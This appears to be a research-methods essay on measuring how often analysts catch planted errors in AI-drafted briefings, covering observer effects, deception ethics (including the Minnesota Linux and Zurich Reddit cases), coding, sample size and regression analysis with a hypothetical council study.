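Researchers often call this the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where output rose among closely supervised workers during studies in the 1920s and 1930s. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure it, almost all in health research. Twelve found some evidence of an effect. The reviewers could combine eight studies on the effect of being observed or knowing about the study. In these, the odds of the behaviour being studied rose by 21%, with a margin of error from 3% to 41%. An increase of 21% would raise a catch rate of 30% to about 34%, because it applies to the odds and not to the rate itself.

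The studies varied so much that McCambridge and colleagues doubt there is a single Hawthorne effect. Three controlled studies of health professionals found no effect. There is even less evidence about demand characteristics outside the laboratory. *The effects of demand characteristics on research participant behaviours in non-laboratory settings* (2012) found only a few studies, most of them weak.

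A control group does not solve the problem if being studied changes both groups. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination. Vaccination rose both with and without them, although public health data indicated a decrease, and the researchers wondered whether the trial itself was responsible. In a study of hidden errors, the effect would probably not cancel out between groups, because the instructed group is already searching as hard as it can. Being studied would mainly raise resilience and make the checking gap look too small.

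Experiments that reveal the hypothesis have produced conflicting results. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies that gave participants explicit cues about what the researchers expected. On average, responses moved 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis. On the normal curve, a shift of that size would raise a catch rate from 30% to 38%. But the predicted range for individual results runs from 0.46 standard deviations away from the hypothesis to 0.89 towards it, which would put the same catch rate anywhere from 16% to 64%. Orne had expected some reversals, because people who see too clearly what a researcher wants may respond the opposite way in an effort to be honest.

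Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, told some of their 2,254 participants the hypothesis. The tasks were to share money, judge a moral dilemma and complete an exercise meant to change attitudes towards a group. Learning the hypothesis changed what people believed about the study, but there was no sign that it changed their behaviour.

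This is only mildly reassuring for a study of hidden errors. Someone who learns that a researcher expects generosity still has to decide whether to give money away, whereas an analyst who learns that a researcher is interested in errors knows to look for them. A similar hint about security raised detection by 40 points or more in the 2022 code review experiment. The general effect of being studied is probably modest by comparison, so the researcher should worry most about anything that hints at errors.

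### Where the purpose leaks out

Such hints often come from routine parts of a study:

| Leak | What the analyst may infer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment text: "a study of trust in AI" | Someone is testing whether she trusts the AI too much | Advertise the task: "write a short policy recommendation" |
| Consent form: "how people detect errors" | The briefing contains errors | Describe the task, risks and recordings, and promise a full explanation at the end |
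| Comprehension question: "Is the AI always accurate?" | The AI may be wrong today | Ask only about the task, such as who will read the recommendation, and leave questions about AI until the end |
| Confidence rating after each item | Any item could be wrong | Ask for ratings after she has submitted her work |
| Eye tracker | The researcher cares which figures she reads | Record the screen and the document's editing history instead |
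| Feedback between rounds | The AI has made mistakes and may make more | Give no results until the study is over |

Some of these remedies have drawbacks. After an hour of writing, the analyst may not remember how sure she was of each figure. If the researcher needs a rating for every item, she can ask only a randomly chosen half of the analysts for ratings and check whether the other half catch fewer errors. In Clare and Levine's experiment, a single question about honesty made participants think about honesty far more often, so repeated ratings could have a large effect.

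An eye tracker can show whether the analyst looked at the wrong total, but not whether she added up the costs. A researcher who needs to know where analysts looked should use the tracker in both groups and run some uninstructed analysts without it. Feedback is harder to make harmless, because seeing a failure may make people more watchful. If the design requires feedback, the researcher should measure resilience using only the results from before the first feedback.

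She should keep any warning the analysts see every day. If their usual AI tool displays a notice that it can make mistakes, removing the notice would make the study less like their work.

The setting can matter as much as the wording. Orne's team seated people in a comfortable, well-lit room for four hours with ice water and a sandwich. One group had signed an alarming release form and had a red panic button. A control group of ten had no button and believed they were controls. On 13 of 14 measures, the two groups differed in the direction that researchers had attributed to sensory deprivation, although nobody had been deprived of anything. A consent form full of warnings about concealed procedures could similarly make analysts wary.

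Orne also suggested a way to check, before the study begins, whether its materials reveal its purpose. The researcher shows the recruitment text, consent form, briefing and questions to perhaps 20 people like the intended participants. Without doing the task, they guess what the study is about and what she hopes to find. If six of them guess that it involves mistakes in the briefing, she changes the material and tries again with new people. None of the people who help with this test can take part in the main study.

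### A task that needs the briefing

The best protection against suspicion is a task that makes sense on its own. For example, the analyst could write a one-page recommendation on whether the council should approve the bus route within a yearly budget of 9.5 million. She needs the total cost to decide, and the route fits the budget at the printed total of 8.9 million but not at the correct total of 9.9 million. The error therefore affects her recommendation, and the instructions don't need to mention checking.

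Pay should depend on the result, roughly as success at work does. The researcher might pay each analyst $60 for the session, plus $20 if two council officers rate her recommendation in the top quarter for usefulness. The analyst knows only that she should write something useful. The officers have the correct figures, so a recommendation based on the wrong total will score badly.

Checking should also take time away from other tasks, as it does at work. If everyone has to stay for two hours, an analyst who finishes early may add up the columns out of boredom. If she can leave as soon as she finishes, she may hurry more than she would at her own desk, where her reputation is at stake. A good compromise is to give her a second ordinary task with the same deadline, such as answering a resident's letter, so that time spent on the accounts leaves less for the letter.

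A bonus for accuracy would undermine the concealment. Suppose the researcher promises $20 for a recommendation with no wrong figures. Comparing the driver costs with the accounts would still cost the analyst $8 of her time. With a 2% chance of an error and a 60% chance of finding it, the check would earn her only 0.02 × 0.6 × $20 = $0.24 on average. But she may reason that nobody would offer such a bonus unless some figures were wrong. If she now puts the chance of an error at 80%, she would expect the same check to earn her $9.60, which is more than the $8 it costs her.

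A bonus for each error found acts mainly as a hint that there are errors to find, which puts an uninstructed analyst in nearly the same position as an instructed one. It is therefore suitable only for the instructed group, whose members are supposed to try their hardest. Even there, the researcher should deduct something for false challenges, so that nobody profits from objecting to everything.

### Finding out who guessed

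Some analysts will guess the purpose however careful the researcher is, so she needs to ask them about it at the end. Orne warned of a "pact of ignorance", in which participants hide that they saw through the study because they don't want to spoil it, and researchers avoid finding out because they don't want to lose their data. A question such as "You didn't realise the error was deliberate, did you?" encourages participants to say they didn't.

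The researcher should start with an open question ("What do you think this study was about?"), then ask whether anything in the briefing seemed odd, and only then ask whether the analyst suspected a deliberate error and, if so, when. Orne recommended encouraging people who answer "I don't know" to guess, and using an interviewer who doesn't know how they behaved. But a guess made under pressure is weak evidence of what someone thought during the task, so the interviewer should record whether each answer came unprompted.

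The answers are easier to use if the researcher grades them:

| Grade | Example answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | "How people write recommendations" |
| 1 | "Whether people trust AI" |
| 2 | "Whether we would check the numbers" |
| 3 | "You put in a wrong total to see who would notice" |

Catching an error gives people a reason to suspect that someone planted it, so excluding everyone with a grade of 2 or 3 can make resilience look too low. Suppose 30 of 100 uninstructed analysts catch the wrong total. Afterwards, 12 of these 30 and four of the other 70 say they suspected a test. Excluding all 16 leaves 18 catches among 84 people, and resilience falls from 30% to 21%. Much of that drop may come from removing people because they succeeded.

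The timing of the suspicion matters more. If only three analysts suspected a test before they reached the error, and all three caught it, excluding them leaves 27 catches among 97 people, or 28%. The researcher should write down her exclusion rule before seeing any results, then report the figures with and without the excluded analysts. Figures of 30% and 28% would suggest that suspicion made little difference. If the two were far apart, she would need a better cover task. People may misremember when they became suspicious, but a screen recording can help, for instance by showing that an analyst checked every figure from the first page.

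### Consent without the full story

Leaving the purpose out of the consent form is *incomplete disclosure*. Telling participants something false, for example that an expert has checked the briefing, is *deception*. A study of hidden errors can usually avoid such lies. The researcher can truthfully say that she prepared the briefing with an AI system and will explain more at the end. But she has still given participants a false figure without warning them, so an ethics board will probably apply its rules on deception.

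The American Psychological Association's (APA) draft revision of its ethics code, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), keeps the main rules of the current code. It permits deception only if a study cannot achieve its value without it, and never if physical pain or severe emotional distress is foreseeable. Psychologists must explain the deception as soon as feasible and, at the latest, immediately after data collection. They must also let participants withdraw their data. The APA was still revising the code in August 2026, when its convention programme, *Ethics Committee Presents*, listed a session on the draft.

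University ethics boards in the United States apply similar tests. Boise State University requires its board to find that the study carries no more than minimal risk, that the altered consent won't harm participants' rights or welfare, and that the research would not be practicable without it. Participants must also receive further information afterwards where appropriate. The University of Nevada, Reno's *342. Informed Consent and Incomplete Disclosure or Deception* requires researchers to give the board enough information to judge whether they could answer their question without concealment, and a researcher studying resilience has a strong case that they could not.

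Some low-risk American studies are exempt from full review, but they may deceive people only if those people agree beforehand to be unaware of the study's purpose or misled about it. The US Department of Health and Human Services published an advisory committee's guidance on this exemption (HHS, 2017). In one of the committee's examples, restaurant customers agree to complete a survey after their meal, knowing that the researchers will reveal some aspects of the study only at the end. They don't know that the study is about tipping. The analysts could sign a similar statement: "We will explain some aspects of this study, including its full purpose, only after you have finished."

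This sentence may make a few analysts suspicious, but the researcher can measure that in the pilot. She should use the same sentence in both groups' forms so that it cannot explain a difference between the groups.

The debriefing has to correct any false belief that the study created. Brigham Young University (BYU) expects researchers to explain the true purpose, the reason for the concealment and whatever they withheld or misrepresented. The researcher should give the analyst the correct total and explain that the wrong one was inserted for the study. Otherwise she may remember the wrong cost or blame the AI system for a mistake it didn't make. Analysts who saw the correct version of a passage need an explanation too, because they may have wondered whether it was wrong.

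Debriefing can also upset participants. In another of the HHS committee's examples, students use a simulated dating app and a member of the research team, posing as a date, rejects them. The committee would not exempt this study, because many students would feel humiliated even after learning the truth. Missing an error in a simple sum is much less painful, but an experienced analyst may still be embarrassed. The researcher should tell her in private, explain that many capable people miss such errors when they are busy, and avoid turning the debriefing into an assessment.

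If the first analysts to finish tell their colleagues about the wrong total, those colleagues will know to look for it, and their results will be unusable. The simplest solution is to run all the sessions on the same morning. Otherwise, the researcher can ask the ethics board to let her delay the full explanation until everyone has finished. She should also report how many people withdraw their data. If 30 of 100 analysts catch the error and ten of the 70 who missed it withdraw, the catch rate appears to rise from 30% to 33% (30 out of 90).

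### Two experiments without consent

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip flaws into the Linux kernel, which runs much of the internet. They emailed its maintainers small fixes for real bugs, but each fix would have introduced a new flaw. Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, defended the experiment by saying that whenever a maintainer approved a flawed fix, they immediately pointed out the problem and supplied a correct one, so no flawed fix entered Linux. They had kept each fix under five lines to save the maintainers' time, and believed that exposing the weakness would make the software safer.

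Wu and Lu also argued that they were studying a process, not people. They applied for an ethics review only after critics objected to the paper's abstract, and the university's board then decided that the work was not human research. In *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a letter to the conference that had accepted the paper, the critics argued that the researchers had experimented on the developers. The critics have the stronger case on this point, because the process consisted of people reading emails and deciding whether to trust them. Wu and Lu apologised for wasting the maintainers' time.

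The dispute escalated in April 2021, when a maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, complained about new patches from the university and banned it from contributing. These patches came from a separate project (Tom's Hardware, *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*), and the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board said they appeared to be in good faith (Slashdot, *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*). But the board still had to re-review 435 contributions linked to the university (Tom's Hardware, *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*). The department apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). A handful of planted errors had caused far more work than the researchers had planned for,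 because the maintainers no longer knew which contributions to trust.

Researchers at the University of Zurich caused a similar outcry in 2025. To test whether AI could change people's minds, they had posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments over about four months on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts posed as ordinary users, and some claimed invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers first used an AI model to infer the recipient's age, gender, politics and other personal details from earlier posts. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended.

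The Zurich researchers argued that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible, and that society needs to know how persuasive AI can be before malicious groups exploit it. They said they had read every comment before posting it to keep out harmful content, and that a university ethics committee had reviewed the project. The moderators replied that nobody had agreed to be manipulated, and that other researchers had used the forum's old posts to study AI persuasion without deceiving its users. The committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

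The Zurich team reported in a draft that no user had raised the possibility that AI wrote the comments. This measures whether users challenge comments spontaneously, but without a group told to look for AI-written comments, the experiment couldn't establish whether users could have recognised them if asked. Its secrecy therefore produced little knowledge about error-catching.

Both teams could reasonably argue that warning people would have changed their behaviour, but they could have hidden the purpose of their studies without hiding the studies themselves. The Minnesota team could have asked the leaders of the Linux project for permission and invited maintainers to join a study of code review without revealing which patches were tests. The Zurich team could have recruited volunteers to debate on a private forum and explained the AI's role afterwards. Volunteers would have behaved somewhat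 less naturally, but they could have chosen whether to take part.

### Protecting employees from their employer

The transport analysts have more to lose than Reddit users because their manager could use the results against them. An invitation from the manager is also hard to refuse. The researcher should therefore invite the analysts herself, and the manager should not learn who accepted. The APA's current code allows some research on job effectiveness without consent, but only if it poses no risk to participants' employability. Under the HHS guidance, an exempt study that could identify participants needs a limited ethics review if disclosing their answers could damage their employability or reputation.

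Removing names may not keep individual results private. A manager who reads that none of a department's 14 analysts caught the wrong total knows how each of them did. The researcher can combine results from several departments, store the individual records outside the council, and delete the list linking names to results after the deadline for withdrawing data. Before the study starts, the manager should agree in writing not to ask for individual results or use the findings in appraisals or dismissals.

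Planting errors in live work over several months requires stronger safeguards. Such a study is too long for the HHS exemption, which limits the intervention to a few hours on a single day. The researcher could ask all the analysts to agree to occasional unannounced tests during the year, but they might then check more carefully, as airport staff do when they expect fictional threats. Someone who knows about every planted error also has to read each recommendation before it leaves the department, so that no false figure reaches the council.

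## A worked study: groups, scoring, sample size and analysis

The transport department's 14 analysts are too few to show how often people catch errors unasked, so the researcher recruits the 480 policy analysts she needs from councils across the country. She wants to measure their resilience to errors in AI-drafted briefings, and the checking gap. The results below are hypothetical.

### Four briefings and a late split

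All the analysts work online on the same morning. Each receives four short briefings, one after another, and writes a half-page recommendation based on each of the first three, which concern a car park, a cycle-hire contract and a bridge repair. The researcher has planted nothing in these three, so that the analysts can settle into their usual way of working.

The fourth briefing is about the bus route. It has ten test passages, each with a wrong version and a correct twin that have been through calibration. The researcher makes ten versions of the briefing with one wrong passage each, and an eleventh with none. When an analyst submits her third recommendation, the software assigns her at random to a group and a version:

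| Group | Request for the fourth briefing | One wrong passage | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed | "Please write a half-page recommendation from this briefing." | 200 analysts | 40 analysts |
| Instructed | "Please find and describe all the errors you can in this briefing." | 200 analysts | 40 analysts |

For each error, 20 analysts in each group read the version that contains it and the rest read the correct version. Both groups have the same deadline and can use the council's accounts, the web, a calculator and the AI system that drafted the briefings. The instructed analysts don't write a fourth recommendation, so they can spend all their time searching for errors.

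Because the split comes so late, both groups have had the same experience until then, and anyone who dropped out earlier did so without knowing their group. In the 2022 code review experiment by Braz and colleagues, most people who opened the study never finished it, and it is hard to know whether the longer instructions made some of them quit.

The fully correct version helps the researcher interpret cases where analysts reject the whole briefing without giving a reason. If five of the 200 uninstructed analysts whose briefing contains an error do this (2.5%), and so does one of the 40 whose briefing has no error (also 2.5%), the error probably had little to do with the rejections.

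### What counts as a challenge

For each analyst, the researcher records how she reacted to the wrong passage:

| Code | Reaction | Example that counts | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No reaction | Copies the wrong total | |
| 1 | Silent correction | Writes 9.9 million instead of 8.9 million | Leaves the total out |
| 2 | Outside check | Searches the web for the passenger survey | Searches for the council's address |
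| 3 | Question to the AI | "How did you get 8.9 million?" | "Summarise the costs" |
| 4 | Rejection | Refuses to use the survey because she can't find it | Discards the briefing because it is badly written |
| 5 | Report to someone | Emails the officer who asked for the recommendation | Remarks that AI is unreliable |

The codes describe how an analyst responded to the error without ranking the responses. For example, a silent correction puts the right figure in front of the council, while an analyst who makes an outside check may misread the accounts and keep the wrong figure. An analyst can receive several codes.

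Resilience is the share of uninstructed analysts with any code from 1 to 5 for the wrong passage. The researcher separately records whether the wrong content reached the recommendation. Some studies measure only this second outcome. For example, Kaate and colleagues recorded whether people adopted the made-up answer that an AI-generated customer profile gave to an unanswerable question (study listed by Blanchard and colleagues).

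Some reactions need a scoring rule. A hint such as "Depots are expensive this year" scores 0, because a reader would not realise that the analyst doubts the total. An objection for the wrong reason counts if following it up would expose the error. Asking for a copy of the invented survey counts as a challenge, but calling it "a bit old" does not. Leaving a detail out counts only if something else shows that the analyst doubted it, since otherwise people who avoid numbers would look vigilant.

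The same rules apply to the correct twins. For these, codes 2 to 5 count as false challenges, and so does changing a correct figure to a wrong one.

The researcher has to settle these rules before she sees any results. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 papers on medical staff who overlooked something visible but unexpected while concentrating on another task. Several of the papers were unclear about what counted as noticing. Hults and colleagues recommend choosing one main criterion and reporting the number of people as well as the percentage, as in "34 of 142 participants (23.9%) noticed".

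### Coding without knowing the group

A coder who knows that an analyst was searching for errors may read a vague remark as a challenge. Deciding whether a sentence questions a figure takes judgement, and medical trials give some idea of how much an assessor's knowledge can affect such judgements. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found no clear effect when all kinds of outcome were pooled. For yes-or-no outcomes that required judgement, however, odds ratios were on average 36% more favourable to the treatment when assessors knew who had received it, with a margin of error from 4% to 57%. *The impact of blinding on trial results* also found, from comparisons within the same trials, that assessors who know the treatment probably overstate its benefits.

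A list of errors looks nothing like a recommendation, so the coders could tell an analyst's group from her original output. To prevent this, an assistant copies out every remark or action that concerns a test passage and puts it in a standard form. The coders see only this extract and the topic of the passage, and decide whether the analyst was questioning the passage. They don't know her group or which version of the briefing she read. Software finds the silent corrections by comparing her recommendation with her version of the briefing, then separates challenges to errors from challenges to correct twins.

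Two coders judge every extract separately. To measure their agreement, the researcher calculates Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose one coder judges that 48 of the 200 uninstructed analysts challenged the passage with the error, the other judges that 50 did, and 44 analysts are counted by both. The coders agree about 190 analysts, or 95%. Two coders who assigned 48 and 50 challenges at random would agree 63% of the time, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) = 0.86.

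Raw agreement is especially misleading for false challenges because they are rare. If two coders each record a false challenge in 2% of the clean items but never in the same item, they still agree on 96% of the items. Kappa is then slightly below zero, which means their agreement is no better than chance and their judgements of false challenges are unreliable.

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, two of the researchers agreed on 75% of a sample of programmers' messages and actions, with a kappa of 0.63, but they had to choose among many categories. For a yes-or-no decision, the researcher can reasonably ask her coders to reach a kappa of 0.8 on pilot material before they start. A third person, who also doesn't know which group each participant was in, settles disagreements. The researcher reports the kappa from before the disagreements were settled.

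The coders should ignore what analysts say after learning about the error. In both code review experiments, Braz and colleagues checked their coding against developers' statements about whether they had found the flaw. That can clear up an ambiguous comment, but it also lets people claim a catch they didn't make. The researcher can use the later interviews to explain misses, but not to change the codes.

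### What the logs can show

The software saves each draft with a timestamp, along with chat messages, emails to the officer, web searches, calculator entries and the pages of the accounts that the analyst opens. Before the study, the researcher writes down which action could expose each error. Adding the three costs could expose the wrong total, searching for the title could expose the invented survey, and comparing two dates in the text could expose the error in the passenger trend. An analyst can compare the dates without leaving any trace.

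Counting actions alone would be a mistake, because people can check a lot without checking the part that is wrong. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who failed. How much they typed or moved the cursor did not distinguish the two outcomes, and neither eye movements nor heart rate did so reliably.

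Time without typing doesn't prove that someone is checking either, because people also stop typing when they daydream. People can also look in the relevant place and still fail to deal with the problem, as 26 of 40 participants did in one patient-deterioration simulation that Hults and colleagues reviewed.

The logs are most useful for finding where the process broke down. If 130 of the 152 analysts who missed an error never took the action that could have exposed it, the council's main problem is that analysts aren't checking. If most of them added up the costs and still copied the wrong total, the problem is that they either didn't notice the discrepancy or didn't object to it.

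### How many people

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give this formula for comparing two percentages:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that the researcher expects in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means that she accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Squaring their sum gives about 7.85. If she expects resilience of 24% and capacity of 60%, she needs

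7.85 × (0.24 × 0.76 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.36² ≈ 26 analysts per group.

Smaller differences take far more data:

| Comparison | Expected rates | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed and instructed analysts | 24% and 60% | 26 people |
| Uninstructed analysts with two different interfaces | 24% and 34% | 320 people |
| False challenges in two groups | 4% and 1.3% | about 550 clean items |

These figures are approximate. A variant of the formula in *Statistical primer* gives 29 instead of 26, so 30 would be a safer minimum.

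With only 26 analysts per group, the researcher would probably detect the gap but would have only a rough estimate of its size. An observed gap of 36 points would have a margin of error of 25, so the true gap could be anywhere from 11 to 61 points. Naqvi and colleagues recommend planning for a narrow enough margin when the question is how large an effect is. To measure the gap to within 10 points, she needs 163 analysts per group. With 200 per group, the margin is about 6 points for resilience, 7 for capacity and 9 for the gap.

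The study is still too small to compare two interfaces. Suppose the council wants to know whether highlighting unverified figures would raise resilience from 24% to 34%. With 200 uninstructed analysts per interface, the researcher would have only about a 60% chance of detecting that improvement. If the true improvement were 5 percentage points, she would need about 1,220 analysts per interface for an 80% chance of detecting it.

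She should therefore choose the expected difference carefully. Published effects tend to be too large, because small studies reach significance mainly when they overestimate the effect. Naqvi and colleagues also warn against taking the difference from a small pilot, and advise planning for the smallest difference that would matter. If the council would buy the new interface only if it led to at least ten extra catches per hundred errors, the researcher should plan for a difference of 10 percentage points.

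False challenges come in clusters, because someone who queries one correct figure is more likely to query another. The *design effect* shows how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of items per person, and ICC is the intracluster correlation. It measures how alike one person's responses are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's responses) to 1 (identical). Each group of 240 analysts reads 2,200 clean items, about nine each. If the ICC is 0.1, the design effect is about 1.8, and the 2,200 items give about as much information as 1,200 independent ones, which is more than the 550 she needs.

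The same formula applies if whole departments receive an interface together. With 14 analysts per department and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.65. The researcher then needs 528 analysts per interface instead of 320, or about 38 departments.

All these numbers refer to usable results. If she expects to lose 10% of her analysts, she has to recruit 534 to end up with 480.

### From counts to a checking gap

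Suppose 48 of the 200 uninstructed analysts challenge the error (24%), and 120 of the 200 instructed analysts find it (60%). The checking gap is 36 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 27 to 45. The ratio of resilience to capacity is 24/60 = 40%, with an interval from 30% to 52%.

The difference shows how many extra catches a request to search would produce, and the ratio shows how much of their ability people use unasked. Two errors can have the same ratio but very different differences. If analysts catch 8% of one error unasked and 20% when told to look, the ratio is 40% and the difference is 12 points. If they catch 36% and 90% of another, the ratio is still 40%, but the difference is 54 points. Asking analysts to look would help far more with the second error.

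To use all the data at once, the researcher fits a *mixed logistic regression*, a model of the odds that a given analyst challenges a given passage:

log odds of a challenge = a + b × told + c × wrong + d × (told × wrong) + person + passage

"Told" is 1 for instructed analysts and 0 for the others, and "wrong" is 1 if the passage contains the error. The person term allows for some analysts objecting more than others, and the passage term allows for some passages attracting more objections. Both are *random effects*, so the model treats these analysts and passages as samples from a larger population. The researcher should also let the effects of "wrong" and "told" vary between passages, because some errors are harder to see than others, and being told to look for errors helps more with some than with others.

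The number d shows whether the instruction helps people tell errors from correct passages or only makes them more willing to object. Say uninstructed analysts challenge 24% of wrong passages and 4% of correct ones, while instructed analysts challenge 60% and 10%. In the uninstructed group, the odds of a challenge are 7.6 times as high for a wrong passage as for a correct one. In the instructed group, they are 13.5 times as high. Ignoring the person and passage terms, d is the logarithm of 13.5/7.6, or about 0.6. If d were zero, the instruction would have raised the odds of a challenge by the same factor for wrong and correct passages.

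Odds are hard to interpret, so the researcher should convert the model's results back into average percentages before reporting the gap.

The passage term matters because the ten errors are a small sample too. The margin of 9 points covers only these ten errors. If the true gap varies between errors with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin for errors of this kind in general is about 13 points. Getting it below about 9 would require more errors, even with thousands more analysts.

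With only three or four errors, the model can't estimate how much errors vary. The researcher can instead enter each error as an ordinary predictor, as Dissanayake and colleagues did with their programming tasks, and limit her conclusions to those errors.

A study can also have plenty of material but too few people. Hults and colleagues describe a study by Garg and colleagues that used brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. In routine readings, neuroradiologists missed the lesions in 21 patients and caught them in the other 39 (65%). Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients (92.5%). But only two readers received the instruction, so their individual skill may explain more of the 27.5-point gap than the instruction does.

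### Why only the first error counts

The researcher could get more data by planting five errors per analyst. With an ICC of 0.2, the design effect would be 1.8, so 1,000 encounters with errors would provide as much information as about 556 independent ones. That is still far more than 200, and it would cut the margin for resilience from about 6 points to under 4.

However, catching one error may prompt an analyst to look for more, so the extra data would partly measure deliberate searching. Hults and colleagues treat only the first unexpected thing as an unambiguous test of what people notice when they aren't looking for it. Counting only the first error an analyst notices does not solve the problem, because several errors give her several chances to notice one.

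The main result should use only the first error that each analyst meets, whether or not she notices it. Analysts who missed the first error have not been alerted, but they are probably less careful than average, so including their second error would make resilience look too low. Later errors can show how people change after a catch or a miss.

### Asking the same people to look twice

In a two-pass study, the same people first do a task without being told to look for errors, and then search for them. Suppose 200 analysts each write a recommendation from a briefing that contains one error, and 48 catch it. The researcher then asks everyone to go back and find all the errors. Another 72 catch it, and 80 never do.

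The totals match those of the two separate groups, 24% and 60%, but the researcher now knows which analysts missed the error at first and found it later. There are 72 of them, 47% of the 152 who first missed it. She can interview these 72 about what changed, and offer training to the 80 who never found it.

However, as in the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, some of the late catches may come from the second reading rather than the instruction. To separate these effects, she needs a control group that rereads the briefing without being told to search. She could, for example, ask this group to rewrite the recommendation for residents instead of councillors. Both groups should get the same extra time.

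| Result | Told to search on the second look | Second look for another reason |
|---|---|---|
| Caught the error the first time | 48 | 48 |
| Caught it the second time | 72 | 20 |
| Never caught it | 80 | 132 |

In this example, about 20 of the 72 late catches would have happened without the instruction. The instruction accounts for the other 52, or 26 percentage points, with an interval from 18 to 34. Without the control group, the researcher would have attributed all 72 catches, or 36 percentage points, to the instruction.

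People can improve on a second attempt even if nobody tells them to search. In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues had 60 people without pilot training land a simulated plane twice. On the first landing, 42 failed to notice a truck driving onto the runway. They then answered a questionnaire that included a question about whether they had seen anything on or above the runway. On the second landing, 30 missed a small plane crossing their path. Fifteen people who had missed the truck noticed the plane, while only three noticed the truck but missed the plane. The questionnaire, practice or the different hazard may explain the improvement, so between the two looks the researcher should not ask her analysts anything about the briefing.

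A significance test can't replace the control group. In their 2021 experiment, Braz and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares how many people change in each direction. Twenty developers went from missing the flaw to finding it. Nobody could change in the other direction, because those who had already found it did not need to look again. The published p-value of about 0.00002 is the test's result for 20 changes in one direction and none in the other. It shows that some people found the flaw on the second look, but not that they found it because of the warning.

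Another limitation of the two-pass study is that its 60% comes from people who have read the briefing twice, so it may overstate what they would find in a single search. The researcher can't reverse the order to test this, because analysts who have already searched for errors can't then read without expecting them. To measure what people can find on a first reading, the researcher still needs a separate instructed group.

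### What to register in advance

Before the first session, the researcher should publish a dated plan, or deposit it under embargo if publication could reveal the purpose to participants. It should contain:

- the exact wording of both requests, and the time and tools that each group gets
- all ten errors with their correct twins, and the action that could expose each one
- the main outcome, which is any code from 1 to 5 for the wrong passage, and the rules for hints, omissions and rejections of the whole briefing
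- the expected rates and where they come from, the significance level, the power and the number of analysts at which she will stop
- the rules for excluding analysts who suspected a test, and for handling those who leave after the split
- the regression model, and what she will do if it fails to produce stable estimates
- any comparisons between types of error or groups of people that she wants to treat as more than exploratory.

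Before she knows the gap, she should also decide and write down which result would change the council's practice. For example, a gap above 20 points might justify setting aside time for checking.

### Conclusions that don't follow

Some mistakes come from confusing studies of capacity with studies of resilience. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged whether answers that an AI system had extracted from science articles were correct. About 30% of the answers were wrong. The study compared ways to help participants judge, such as showing them the most relevant passages. Its accuracy scores are closer to capacity than to resilience, because every participant knew that their task was to judge the answers.

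Other mistakes can follow even from a well-designed study:

| Tempting conclusion | Why it doesn't follow |
|---|---|
| "Only 24% caught the error, so the analysts need training." | If 60% can find it when asked, many of them already have the skill. |
| "Nobody objected, so nobody noticed." | Some may have noticed and kept quiet. |
| "They opened the accounts, so they checked the total." | They may have looked up something else. |
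| "Catches rose from 24% to 34%, so people are better at spotting errors." | They may be objecting to more of everything. Compare the false challenges. |
| "The gap shrank, so checking improved." | Capacity may have fallen while resilience stayed the same. |
| "The odds ratio is 4.75, so instructed analysts were 4.75 times as likely to find the error." | They were 2.5 times as likely (60% against 24%). |
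| "Resilience was 24%, so 76% of errors at work get through." | The study used selected errors in a single task, and real work may include later checks by other people. |
| "The two interfaces did not differ significantly, so they are equally good." | The study may have been too small to detect a useful difference. |

Reporting the interval is an easy way to avoid the last mistake. Suppose analysts catch 24% of errors with the old interface and 29% with the new one, with 200 analysts in each group. The difference is 5 points, with an interval from −4 to 14, so the new interface may be slightly worse than the old one, or it may deliver more than the 10 points the council wanted. Naqvi and colleagues explain that calculating the study's power after such a result, as some researchers do, adds nothing to the p-value.
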